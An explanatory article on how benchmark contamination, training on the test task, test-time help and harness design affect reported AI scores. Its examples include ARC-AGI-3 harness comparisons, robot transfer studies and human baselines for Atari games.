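Wei and colleagues searched the pretraining data and counted a test example as clean if no run of about 13 consecutive words from it appeared there. Only 14 of the 1,000 examples in the first round of ANLI were clean. However, 97.3% of the overlaps were in the background passages, which come from Wikipedia, and not in the sentences that the model had to judge. Seeing a passage during pretraining doesn't reveal whether a newly written sentence follows from it.

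A common next step is to compare the score on clean examples with the score on all examples. Here FLAN scored 57.1% on the 14 clean examples and 48.1% overall. The first score represents only eight correct answers, so the comparison has almost no statistical value. The comparison was more useful for PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical problems, where 896 of 1,838 examples were clean and FLAN scored 1.7% lower on them than overall. In 93 PIQA examples, both the problem and its solution overlapped with the pretraining data. Across all their datasets, Wei and colleagues found no sign that overlap had raised scores much.

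That conclusion covers leaked examples but not task contamination. A search for 13-word runs from a trivia test will not flag a page of different trivia questions, even though that page trains the model on the task. The search can also miss a test question that someone has translated, paraphrased or stored in another file format.

Looking for the task itself is much harder to automate. Li and Flanigan did it for Alpaca and Vicuna, two models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA on small public datasets. They searched for typical instruction patterns and read the matches. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE, a language-inference task, and Vicuna's score on it was 10.6% higher than LLaMA's. But Alpaca's largest improvement, 24.2%, was on a task for which they found no examples. These results don't show whether the search missed some examples or Alpaca improved for another reason.

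### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

If nobody outside the company can search a model's training data, testers can still use a dataset created after the developers collected that data, because the model can't have trained on it. Google DeepMind relied on the same reasoning when it tested SIMA 2 on the game ASKA.

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from early GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. Of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 and newer in 56. For each combination, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the dataset's most common answer.

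Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan's cleanest comparison used newer datasets and excluded every case in which the model could produce examples of the task on request. In the remaining 51 combinations, a model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin only once.

Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the weaker results on newer datasets. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and fine-tuned a smaller model on each remaining task. Its accuracy was unrelated to the dataset's year of release (R² = 0.001). However, a task that is easy after fine-tuning could still be hard to understand from an instruction alone.

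The result of one in 51 probably overstates the case for another reason. The models with the oldest training data have the most "newer" datasets, and several of those models were also the weakest. Excluding models that could produce examples may also have removed some of the stronger ones, since a capable model can generate an example of a task it never trained on. Comparing two versions of GPT-3 avoids part of this problem. From text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, whereas a general gain in ability should have raised both.

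The study is evidence of how contamination can distort a comparison, but all 12 models date from 2023 or earlier, so it provides little evidence of how current models would do on new tasks.

A dataset's publication date can mislead about what a model has seen. Dataset creators sometimes try their questions on a commercial model before publication. Li and Flanigan suspect that a model saw FOMC, a dataset about statements from the US central bank, in this way, because its creators had tested it on GPT-3 models and OpenAI may have used the submitted material for later updates. A new dataset can also contain old questions or an old kind of task. For example, only the wording would be new in another collection of trivia questions published today.

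### Rewriting the task

A tester can also change a task's form while keeping its difficulty about the same. A model that has memorised the published version should then score lower. LIBERO-PRO applies this idea to robots, with changes that make a memorised motion fail.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used rewriting to investigate why newer language models scored so well. They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had been through pretraining but no separate instruction tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, and GSM8K, which has word problems in arithmetic. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report adding instructions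 and question-answer formats to pretraining. To compare the groups fairly, they fitted this formula:

A = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in its pretraining, and *r* is the accuracy from guessing. *c*ₑ is the level of computing power at which models begin to do better than guessing, and α is how quickly accuracy rises after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are at equal computing power. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

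Leaked questions could produce such a lead. To test that explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI). The usual procedure computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable as its choice. With this procedure, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the same answers as options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

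The questions and correct answers were the same in both versions, so memorised answers are an unlikely cause. Newer models seem to have had more practice at answering multiple-choice questions. When the researchers made the reverse change and tested MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead disappeared there as well, which supports this explanation.

Rewriting can therefore separate knowledge of particular questions from practice with a format, but a model that has practised a task in many forms will pass most rewritten versions of it. A lower score after rewriting is also ambiguous. Sanh and colleagues tried ten phrasings of a language-inference task on GPT-3. The model scored 58.8% with the phrasing OpenAI had published and close to 50%, the score from guessing, with the other nine. The gap could be a sign of memorisation or of sensitivity to wording. Testing the same rewrites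 on a comparable model that can't have seen the original would help to distinguish the two.

### Looking for knowledge that the prompt did not supply

A model's output can show that the model has seen a benchmark before if it contains information missing from the prompt. Li and Flanigan tested for this with Spider, a dataset for turning ordinary questions into database queries. They left the table and column names out of the prompt and counted how often the model still produced a query identical to the one in the dataset. Later models did so more often, and models that produced more identical queries also did better on the task when the names were supplied, with a correlation of about 0.9.

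An obvious table name, such as "students", is easy to guess, so a single match means little. The correlation is also limited evidence, because better models would guess more names correctly and write better queries even without contamination. Li and Flanigan say they can't determine how much of the improvement contamination caused.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People see colours, but a language model receives a table of digits from 0 to 9. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours on the benchmark's website, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any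 colours.

The model is unlikely to have matched both digits to their colours by luck. Even if it had known which ten colours the benchmark uses, guessing would have matched both only once in 90 attempts. Its training data almost certainly included ARC material, which isn't surprising, since hundreds of the tasks have been public since 2019, along with many discussions of how to solve them. The match doesn't show that the private test tasks leaked, or that knowing the format made those tasks much easier.

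Finding nothing with this kind of check proves very little, because a model may have trained on thousands of examples without reproducing any when asked. Asking Alpaca for examples did not expose contamination that Li and Flanigan had already found by reading its training data.

### Private test sets and dense practice

The strongest of these checks against leaks is never to publish the questions. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private ones. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. Teams saw their scores on the semi-private tasks during the contest, but the private tasks decided the final result, so a team couldn't win just by adjusting its program to raise the visible score.

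Keeping test tasks secret stops developers from training a model on those exact tasks, but the tasks can still resemble the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could exploit the resemblance. A model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks.

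A made-up example shows why that might be enough. Suppose every task combines two of 100 basic rules, such as "mirror the shape" and "fill the holes". There are 4,950 such pairs, so a million random practice tasks would cover each pair about 200 times. A private task from the same source would have a grid that was new to the model but a rule it had practised about 200 times, so even without a leak it would be a new instance of a trained task. Real ARC tasks are more varied, and nobody outside the companies knows how densely any model's practice covers them.

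Chollet and colleagues believe that such overfitting is already happening on both older benchmarks, though they can't tell whether it is deliberate or how much it raises scores. The colour code only partly supports their claim, because it shows that Gemini 3 had been exposed to ARC material but not that it had trained on millions of imitations. The winning competition entry is an openly acknowledged case of training on synthetic tasks. Its creators relied heavily on such tasks and also trained the model further during the test. It solved 24% of the private tasks, so in that case the training fell far short of covering the private set.

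Chollet and colleagues also consider the progress partly real. They think reasoning models can now adapt to tasks somewhat different from what they know, and that this ability makes the new kind of overfitting possible. A model that could only retrieve memorised grids would gain nothing from practice on similar ones.

ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from its public ones because of the risk of such overfitting. The ARC Prize Foundation also wants its official leaderboard to exclude systems that developers have specially prepared for the benchmark, including by training on imitation games. It can prevent special preparation in the harness by running every model with the same short prompt and no added tools, but it has no comparable way to prevent it in a commercial model's training data.

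### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for training a model on the kind of task a test contains. They don't regard this as cheating, unlike training on the test questions themselves, and they doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prevent it. They propose giving every model the same large amount of this training before comparing them.

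They fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. The newer models' leads, 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, shrank to about half a point each and were no longer statistically significant. Fine-tuning improved the older models a lot and the newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

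The researchers then tried to create the effect themselves. They gave copies of the older models one round of the same training and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the leads of the newer models. After further training for both groups, the difference vanished again. The explanation is much more convincing because training could both produce a lead of about the right size and remove it.

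The adjustment can change which model looks best. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well at the same level of training compute.

Equal preparation shows which model is the better starting point for someone who plans to fine-tune it. It can't show how a model handles an unseen task, because after training on 100,000 multiple-choice questions, the task is in-distribution for every model. The method also requires access to the weights, or at least a fine-tuning service, and suitable practice data, which shouldn't exist for a game with secret rules.

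### Whether practice counts against a model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training. At the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to prepare. On this view, training a model on every task that people are likely to need is a legitimate way to make it capable, and developers shouldn't be penalised for it.

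There are good reasons to train a model on many tasks. A user who wants contracts translated has no reason to prefer a model that has never seen a contract. Training on many tasks also seems to help with tasks that weren't in the training. FLAN's average score on held-out task clusters generally rose as Wei and colleagues added other clusters to its training. Tk-Instruct kept improving as the number of training tasks grew, but stopped improving after about 64 examples of each task. If models learned only the skills they were trained on, adding different tasks wouldn't have raised the scores on held-out ones.

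Usefulness and generalisation need different tests. Suppose a company wants an agent to file expense claims in a popular accounting program. It should test the agent on new claims in that program, however much the agent has practised there. A second company uses a program that its own staff wrote, so the agent can't have practised in it. The first company's results are weak evidence of how the agent will perform there, so the second company needs a test in a held-out environment.

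Chollet and colleagues argue that current models can reliably take over a kind of work when their training data cover it well and a program can check the results, but that collecting the data and building the checks is expensive. A developer who relies on practice has to pay for both again in each new field. A model that generalised well would need less data and fewer checks.

Developers can make both claims about the same model if they state which evidence supports each. For example, they might report 90% on new claims in familiar accounting programs and 40% in programs held out of the agent's training, and add that they couldn't check the pretraining data for either. A buyer could use the 90% figure to estimate how well the agent would do in a familiar program. The 40% would be evidence of generalisation to held-out programs, but calling those programs unseen would require checking the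 pretraining data.

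## What the model may use at test time, and the comparisons that show transfer

A model can receive a lot of help with a task that was missing from its original training data. Suppose a robot's training data contain no demonstrations of putting a mug on a plate. One team gives the robot the instruction and starts the test, while another first trains it on 500 demonstrations of the task. If both report 70% success, the first team has evidence that the robot could already do the task without practice, and the second has evidence that it can learn the task from 500 demonstrations. To show how much the robot's earlier training on other tasks contributed, both teams would need to compare it with models that lacked that training.

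### Seven kinds of help

| Help | With the mug and the plate | What success is evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | "Put the mug on the plate" | The model can do the task from a description |
| Demonstration in the prompt | A recording of one successful rollout in the model's input | The model can pick up the task from an example, with its weights unchanged |
| Retrieved examples | At each step, software finds similar moments in 20 recorded rollouts and adds them to the input | The model can adapt recorded actions to the present situation |
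| Repeated tries | Five rollouts, of which the best counts | The model can sometimes do the task |
| Fine-tuning | Training on 500 demonstrations before the test | The model can learn the task from that much data |
| Training during the test | The weights change while the robot works on the task | The model and its training routine can learn the task from what the test supplies |
| Harness | Software logs failed grasps and shows the log to the model before its next move | The model and the software can do the task together |

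Instructions differ in how much information they give. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind robot policy that gets a picture of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl, instead of a sentence. The apple may end up in a different position from the one in the picture, but the picture still shows the robot what success looks like.

Repeated tries support different claims depending on whether the model remembers them. DeepMind's AdA remembered its earlier trials in XLand, so its improvement from trial to trial was evidence of learning. The best of several separate scores, which is what ByteDance kept for Game-TARS, is not evidence of learning. Zeng and colleagues also selected by score for the first result they announced with Schema, their harness for ARC-AGI-3. They ran each public game with Claude Opus 4.8, used Claude Fable 5 to rerun games that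 scored below 80, and kept the higher score, which gave 99%. Their later paper reports about the same score with Fable 5 alone, so the rule made little difference here. In ordinary use, though, users often have no score they can use to decide when to try again.

Training during the test differs from fine-tuning in where the examples come from. For an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a program can create more examples by rotating or recolouring the supplied pairs of grids, train a copy of the model on them, and use that copy to answer. In 2024 this technique reached 53.5% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, compared with about 20% for the winner of the first competition in 2020. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmark, notes that such training can outperform pretrained models. The puzzle remains held out because the program gets only the pairs that a human solver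 would get. Fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of a mug going onto a plate, by contrast, uses data that somebody collected for that particular task.

### Why one score is not enough

When help comes in different amounts, a single score is one point on a curve. The figures in this table are made up.

| Demonstrations of the new task | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 5% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
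| Same network from scratch | 0% | 2% | 20% | 70% |
| Difference, in points | 5 | 33 | 40 | 5 |

Testing only with 1,000 demonstrations would suggest that pretraining hardly matters, while testing with 100 would show an advantage of 40 points. A zero-shot test would miss most of the benefit. It would also have missed it in the world models that predicted almost nothing in held-out games until researchers adapted them. The curve also shows how much data pretraining saves. The pretrained model reaches 60% with 100 demonstrations, while a network trained from scratch needs several times as many. Someone who pays people to record demonstrations may care more about that saving than about the difference in scores.

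DeepMind built RoboCat to learn new tasks quickly from demonstrations. People steer a robot arm through 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, and the developers fine-tune the model on them. In its 2023 announcement, DeepMind reported a 36% success rate on previously unseen tasks after 500 demonstrations of each. A later version, trained on more varied data, more than doubled that rate on the same tasks. After 1,000 demonstrations, the model also picked up gears in 86% of attempts with a kind of arm absent from its earlier training. That arm has a three-fingered hand and needs 14 numbers per action, compared with five or seven for the arms in the training data.

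None of these scores is zero-shot. Bousmalis and colleagues describe a loop in which a fine-tuned copy of the model practises a new task by itself, and the next version trains on those attempts and the original demonstrations. Any task in the loop is therefore in-distribution for the next version, which may score higher than the previous version simply because it trained on that task. Faster learning on tasks that neither version has trained on would be better evidence that varied data help.

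Fine-tuning also produces a new set of weights, and Bousmalis and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned copy may perform worse on the original tasks. Good scores on 20 new tasks could therefore come from 20 separately fine-tuned copies, none of which can do all 20 tasks.

Retrieval avoids this because it doesn't change the model's weights. In *REGENT* (2024), Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues began with a simple program that takes a few demonstrations from a new environment, finds the recorded moment most like the present one, and repeats the action taken then. It competed surprisingly well with large multi-task models. REGENT adds a transformer that has learned to use such examples. At each step, the transformer receives the most similar recorded moments and their actions as input. The final action combines the transformer's output with the action from the most similar moment, which counts for more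 when the match is close.

REGENT outperformed earlier multi-task models in unseen games and simulated robot tasks, with as little as a third of their parameters and a tenth of their pretraining data. The test is few-shot even though REGENT needs no fine-tuning, because the model can look up examples in demonstrations of the new task throughout. The right comparisons are with a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations and with the simple lookup program, which has had no pretraining.

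### How the harness changed ARC-AGI-3 scores

The harness is easy to overlook because a developer can change it without changing the model or the test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game, so OpenAI found this score puzzling and examined how the official harness handled the model's memory.

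The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model's context kept its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the context held about the last 40 screens.

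OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one step to the next, and it used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

Other harnesses raised the score much further. In the paper on Schema, Zeng and colleagues tested the same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can save notes and run code. They also tested it in Schema, which has the model write a program that simulates the game.

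| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games |
| --- | --- |
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and history compacted | 38.3% |
| Codex | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

ARC Prize now runs some models in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter uses the context management designed by the model's developer, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. The next table includes scores from both harnesses, and both kinds are official. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize in September. The others are from its 4 December results, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

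| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The two scores usually quoted for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% without the adapter and 99.9% with it, come from different reasoning settings. The first was at maximum effort and the second at high effort. When both runs used the same setting, the adapter run scored 36 points higher at maximum effort, 45 at high and 60 at medium. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

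Constantin points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. If that setting really turns off private reasoning, Astra had little or no reasoning to retain, so much of the gain must come from how the adapter handles the game's history.

### A fair comparison or a missing memory?

The case for the standard harness is that it treats all models alike. If each provider supplies its own software, a difference in scores may reflect the software, and outsiders can't inspect the reasoning state that OpenAI's adapter passes along. The standard harness also still separates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon by 20 points, while their adapter scores are 2.5 points apart and close to the maximum.

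OpenAI objects that the harness withholds a memory that the product normally has. The company trains its models to reason with their earlier thoughts available, and ChatGPT and Codex also keep those thoughts available. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also do badly at these games. On this view, the standard score understates the performance customers get, and using the same interface doesn't handicap all models equally. The interface lowers Argon's score by 48 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30, so the score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

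The adapter score seems more relevant to the claim that a model can learn unseen games. The adapter supplies no rules or hints, only a record of the model's own play in the current game, and human players also remember their own play. The standard score is more useful for comparing models with a minimal interface. ARC Prize takes a similar position in its testing policy. It considers the two harnesses suited to different questions and keeps their results separate.

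Constantin's headline goes too far in crediting Astra's score to the harness and not the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and reached only 38.3%. Sol played the public games and Astra the semi-private ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of more than 60 points suggests that the newer model contributed a great deal.

News reports have often compared scores from different tests. Constantin notes that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but Sol's score is from the public games and the official leaderboard uses the semi-private ones. Correcting for this is difficult because ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark describes the public games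 as easier than the semi-private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder.

### General harnesses and harnesses built for the benchmark

A harness can also contain part of the solution. If its developers notice that many games involve carrying a key to a door and add a routine for finding keys, the model no longer has to discover that it should look for keys. The score would then partly measure what the developers learned from the games they had seen.

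After OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize co-founder Chollet said in remarks quoted by The Decoder that he accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. Retained reasoning and compaction are acceptable by these criteria. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates a problem of parity, but he considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

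The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The weights and software were the same for both games, so the result depended on which game a tester picked.

Schema is harder to classify. Its developers built it for environments with unknown rules, not for any particular game, and it works in four steps.

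1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness replays the recorded history and reports every wrong prediction.
3. The model searches for a plan inside the program, which uses up no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first surprise.

The third step matters for the score because ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game. A model can try thousands of moves in its own simulation and still appear very efficient.

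Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the Schema harness in turn and tested each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with ordinary prose lowered the score to 58.8%, and dropping the step-by-step check lowered it to 52.4%. These comparisons show which parts help on those games, but not whether Schema is general. The researchers also tried it on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules and no coloured grids. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness.

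Stronger models may need less of this support. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of one coding agent on the public games. One version kept its theory of the game as text. The others had to maintain a runnable simulation, and some were also prompted to simplify it or required to make it reproduce the recorded screens exactly. In the main study, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, switching to a better model or raising the reasoning effort often mattered more than changing the agent version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the text version completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

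Rodionov concludes only that these agents have exhausted the public games. Sol was released after the public games, so it may have trained on material about them, and nobody had tested the agents on held-out games. The competition on the fully private games is a better test of whether a system built by outsiders generalises, since entrants can't adjust their software to games they have never seen. Tufa Labs won it in 2026 with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

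A tester comparing harnesses also has to keep the task fixed. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats the description of a game, the images an agent receives and the commands it can use as parts of the environment. Under this rule, an agent that gets a picture of each screen and one that gets only a table of numbers are taking different tests, even if the game is the same.

### Working out where the ability came from

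A model may do well on a held-out task because training on other tasks helped, because the task is easy to learn, or because the task can be solved without understanding the instruction. All three explanations remain possible even when the developer has reported all the help the model had at test time. Four comparisons help to separate them.

The most basic is with the same network trained from scratch. Both copies get the same data from the new task and enough training to make good use of it. The transfer gain is the difference between them:

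transfer gain = score with pretraining − score from scratch

Magne and colleagues used this comparison for NitroGen, though they reported relative improvements instead of differences in points. The comparison can correct strong intuitions about what a task requires. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2. A similar score from a much larger model would therefore not show that its broad pretraining helped.

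Comparing the model with an untrained network is of little use in zero-shot tests, because the untrained network will nearly always fail. The tester can instead compare models with different kinds of pretraining. This can also check claims that very different domains help each other. For example, to test whether playing games and reading text make a model better with a robot arm, the tester can compare it with a copy pretrained only on robot data.

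In this made-up example, all three models then train on the same 100 demonstrations of a new robot task.

| Pretraining | Success on the new task | Transfer gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | – |
| Robot data only | 58% | 13 points |
| Robot data, games and text | 60% | 15 points |

Pretraining on robot data alone raises success from 45% to 58%, and adding games and text raises it to 60%. The developer could truthfully report only that pretraining on robots, games and text raised success from 45% to 60%, but many readers would then give the games and text much of the credit.

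Even those 2 points may be due to chance. With 100 rollouts per model, the standard error of the difference between 58% and 60% is about 7 points. Each model would need roughly 4,800 rollouts for a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error. Retraining the same network from a different random start can also change its score, and more rollouts of one trained copy don't measure that variation.

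The amount of robot data also has to be equal. If both models train for the same number of steps, the one that also trains on games and text gets fewer robot examples, which could hide a real benefit. If it trains longer to get the same number, the extra training itself might help. A careful study would report both comparisons.

The 2 points also don't measure how useful games and text are by themselves. If a model pretrained only on games and text reached 52%, its transfer gain would be 7 points, but robot data would also provide most of that gain. The 7-point gain is the relevant figure for someone with no robot data, while someone who already has plenty would care about the 2 points.

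### Swapping the instruction and replaying examples

A policy can succeed at a new task without using the instruction if the scene suggests only one thing to do. A tester can check for this by running the same scenes with the instruction removed. If a policy succeeds in 40% of rollouts with the instruction and 34% without it, the instruction accounts for only 6 points. The other 34 points may reflect useful habits, such as picking up the nearest object and putting it in the nearest container, but they don't show that the policy understood the task.

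Swapping the instruction, as LIBERO-PRO does with the salad dressing and the soup, is more informative when the scene allows several tasks and the success check matches the new instruction. For a policy like RoboCat, which gets a picture of the goal, the tester can swap the picture instead.

Replaying the nearest training example tests whether a score requires anything more than stored motions. The lookup program of Grachev and colleagues scored above 90% on LIBERO's trained tasks this way, so a high score on those tasks doesn't require more. If such a program still succeeds in 30% of rollouts on a held-out task, the task is closer to the training data than its name suggests, and a model must exceed 30% to show that it does more than replay.

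The lookup program must have access to the same material as the model. If the model gets 20 demonstrations of the new task, whether for fine-tuning or retrieval, the program should be able to search the same 20. REGENT uses its lookup program as a baseline in this way, which separates what the transformer adds from what the demonstrations already contain.

These comparisons complement each other because a model can pass one and fail another. A model could pass the first test of transfer, beating a copy trained from scratch by 30 points, because pretraining taught it to grasp whatever is in front of it. Removing the instruction would then hardly change its score. Another model could follow every swapped instruction and still gain nothing from training on other domains.

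### When other tasks make a model worse

Negative transfer occurs when the transfer gain is below zero, meaning that training on other tasks makes a model worse at a task. One example comes from Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project in which many laboratories pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. A small policy, RT-1, succeeded in 92% of attempts on a set of skills when trained only on data from Google's own robot, while the same kind of network trained on the pooled data succeeded in 73%. A far larger model, RT-2-X, reached 91% with pooled data.

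A likely reason is that the small network didn't have enough capacity for so many robots. In other cases the tasks conflict. If one set of demonstrations always moves a mug to the left and another always moves it to the right, a policy that can't tell the two apart may learn something in between that is wrong for both. Adding capacity doesn't solve this, but an instruction that distinguishes the two tasks might.

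The Open X-Embodiment results also depended on how much data a robot already had. Where a laboratory had only a small dataset, the small policy usually did better with the pooled data than without it. Whether negative transfer occurs therefore depends on the combination of model, task and data, which a single figure for the whole project would not have shown.

Forgetting can look like negative transfer in a table of scores, but it is a different problem. A fine-tuned copy of RoboCat shows forgetting if it gets worse at its old tasks, and negative transfer if its earlier training makes it worse at the new one. A developer has to test the old tasks again after fine-tuning to detect forgetting, and compare the new task's score with that of a copy trained from scratch to detect negative transfer.

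Experience with other tasks can also mislead a model during a test. ARC Prize examined 160 records of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing ARC-AGI-3. According to Rodionov's summary of the analysis, the models sometimes treated an unfamiliar game like one they knew and applied the wrong idea to it. Such records can explain individual failures, but they don't establish negative transfer, because a model without that experience might have done worse.

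## Choosing a human reference

Comparing a model with a copy trained from scratch can show that pretraining helped, but not whether the model is good at the task. Developers therefore also compare models with people, and may call the result "human-level" or "superhuman". These terms are hard to interpret unless the developer reports which people did the task, how much they had practised and under what conditions they did it.

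### Which human?

| Reference | Who it might be in an Atari game | What a higher score shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | Someone who plays it for the first time, for a few minutes | The model beats a typical first attempt |
| Practised player | Someone who has played it for several evenings | The model beats an ordinary player who knows the game |
| Professional | A paid games tester with two hours of practice in it | The model beats a skilled player who is fairly new to the game |
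| Record holder | The person with the highest registered score | The model beats the best play on record |
| Source of the training data | The agent whose play the model learned to imitate | The model beats its teacher, which may be better or worse than any person |

Gato's "expert score" uses the last kind of reference. For a held-out game, the closest match is a novice, since neither the person nor the model has played the game before. But beating any of these references is not evidence that the game was new to the model. DeepMind's 2015 networks beat a professional at many Atari games after training on those same games.

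Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish "human-level" models, which match people's scores, from "human-like" models, which also make similar mistakes and show uncertainty about the same things. Game scores measure only whether a model is human-level.

### One agent above and below human level

The human-normalised score puts random play at 0 and a chosen human at 1, or 100%:

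human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives this formula for DeepMind's 2015 deep Q-network (DQN), with a professional games tester as the human.

In Atari's Bowling, random play scores 23.1 points and the usual human reference is 160.7, according to *Atari-5* (2022). Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that a perfect game scores 300. An agent that scores 200 would therefore beat the human reference but fall 100 points short of a perfect game.

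- Against the usual human: (200 − 23.1) / (160.7 − 23.1) = 129%
- Against a perfect player: (200 − 23.1) / (300 − 23.1) = 64%

The same 200 points are superhuman by one reference and well short of human by the other.

The gap between random and human scores also affects how to interpret a normalised score. In Double Dunk the gap is only 2.15 points, so each extra point adds about 47 percentage points. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, a perfect agent gets 118%. A normalised score of 150% is therefore only about one point better than the human score in Double Dunk, and is impossible in Pong.

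Some benchmarks don't subtract the random score. For AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues divide a model's score by the median score of the people who played. Random play in Bowling would score 14% by that formula.

### Where the Atari scores come from

For its 2015 paper, DeepMind had a professional games tester practise each game for about two hours and then play about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The tester's average score over those episodes was the human reference. The tester used the same emulator as the network, with the sound off, and couldn't pause, save or reload. The network had trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play.

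The network could also act faster than a person. *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain*, a 2017 review by a researcher who blogs as yobibyte, points out that DeepMind's random player chose an action every sixth frame, or 10 times a second at 60 frames per second, because that is about as fast as a person can press the fire button. DQN chose one every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. In a game like Video Pinball, speed alone can bring a high score.

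Later papers describe such scores differently. *Agent57* (2020) attributes the human score of 7,127.7 for the game Alien to an "average human", while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) attributes it to a professional. Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual baseline a beginner's. The baseline's origin is also uncertain. *GDI* (2021) credits it to the 2013 paper that introduced the Atari suite. The 2026 Pong paper credits its table to DeepMind's 2015 paper, but the table gives a human score of 14.6 for Pong, and the 2015 paper reported 9.3.

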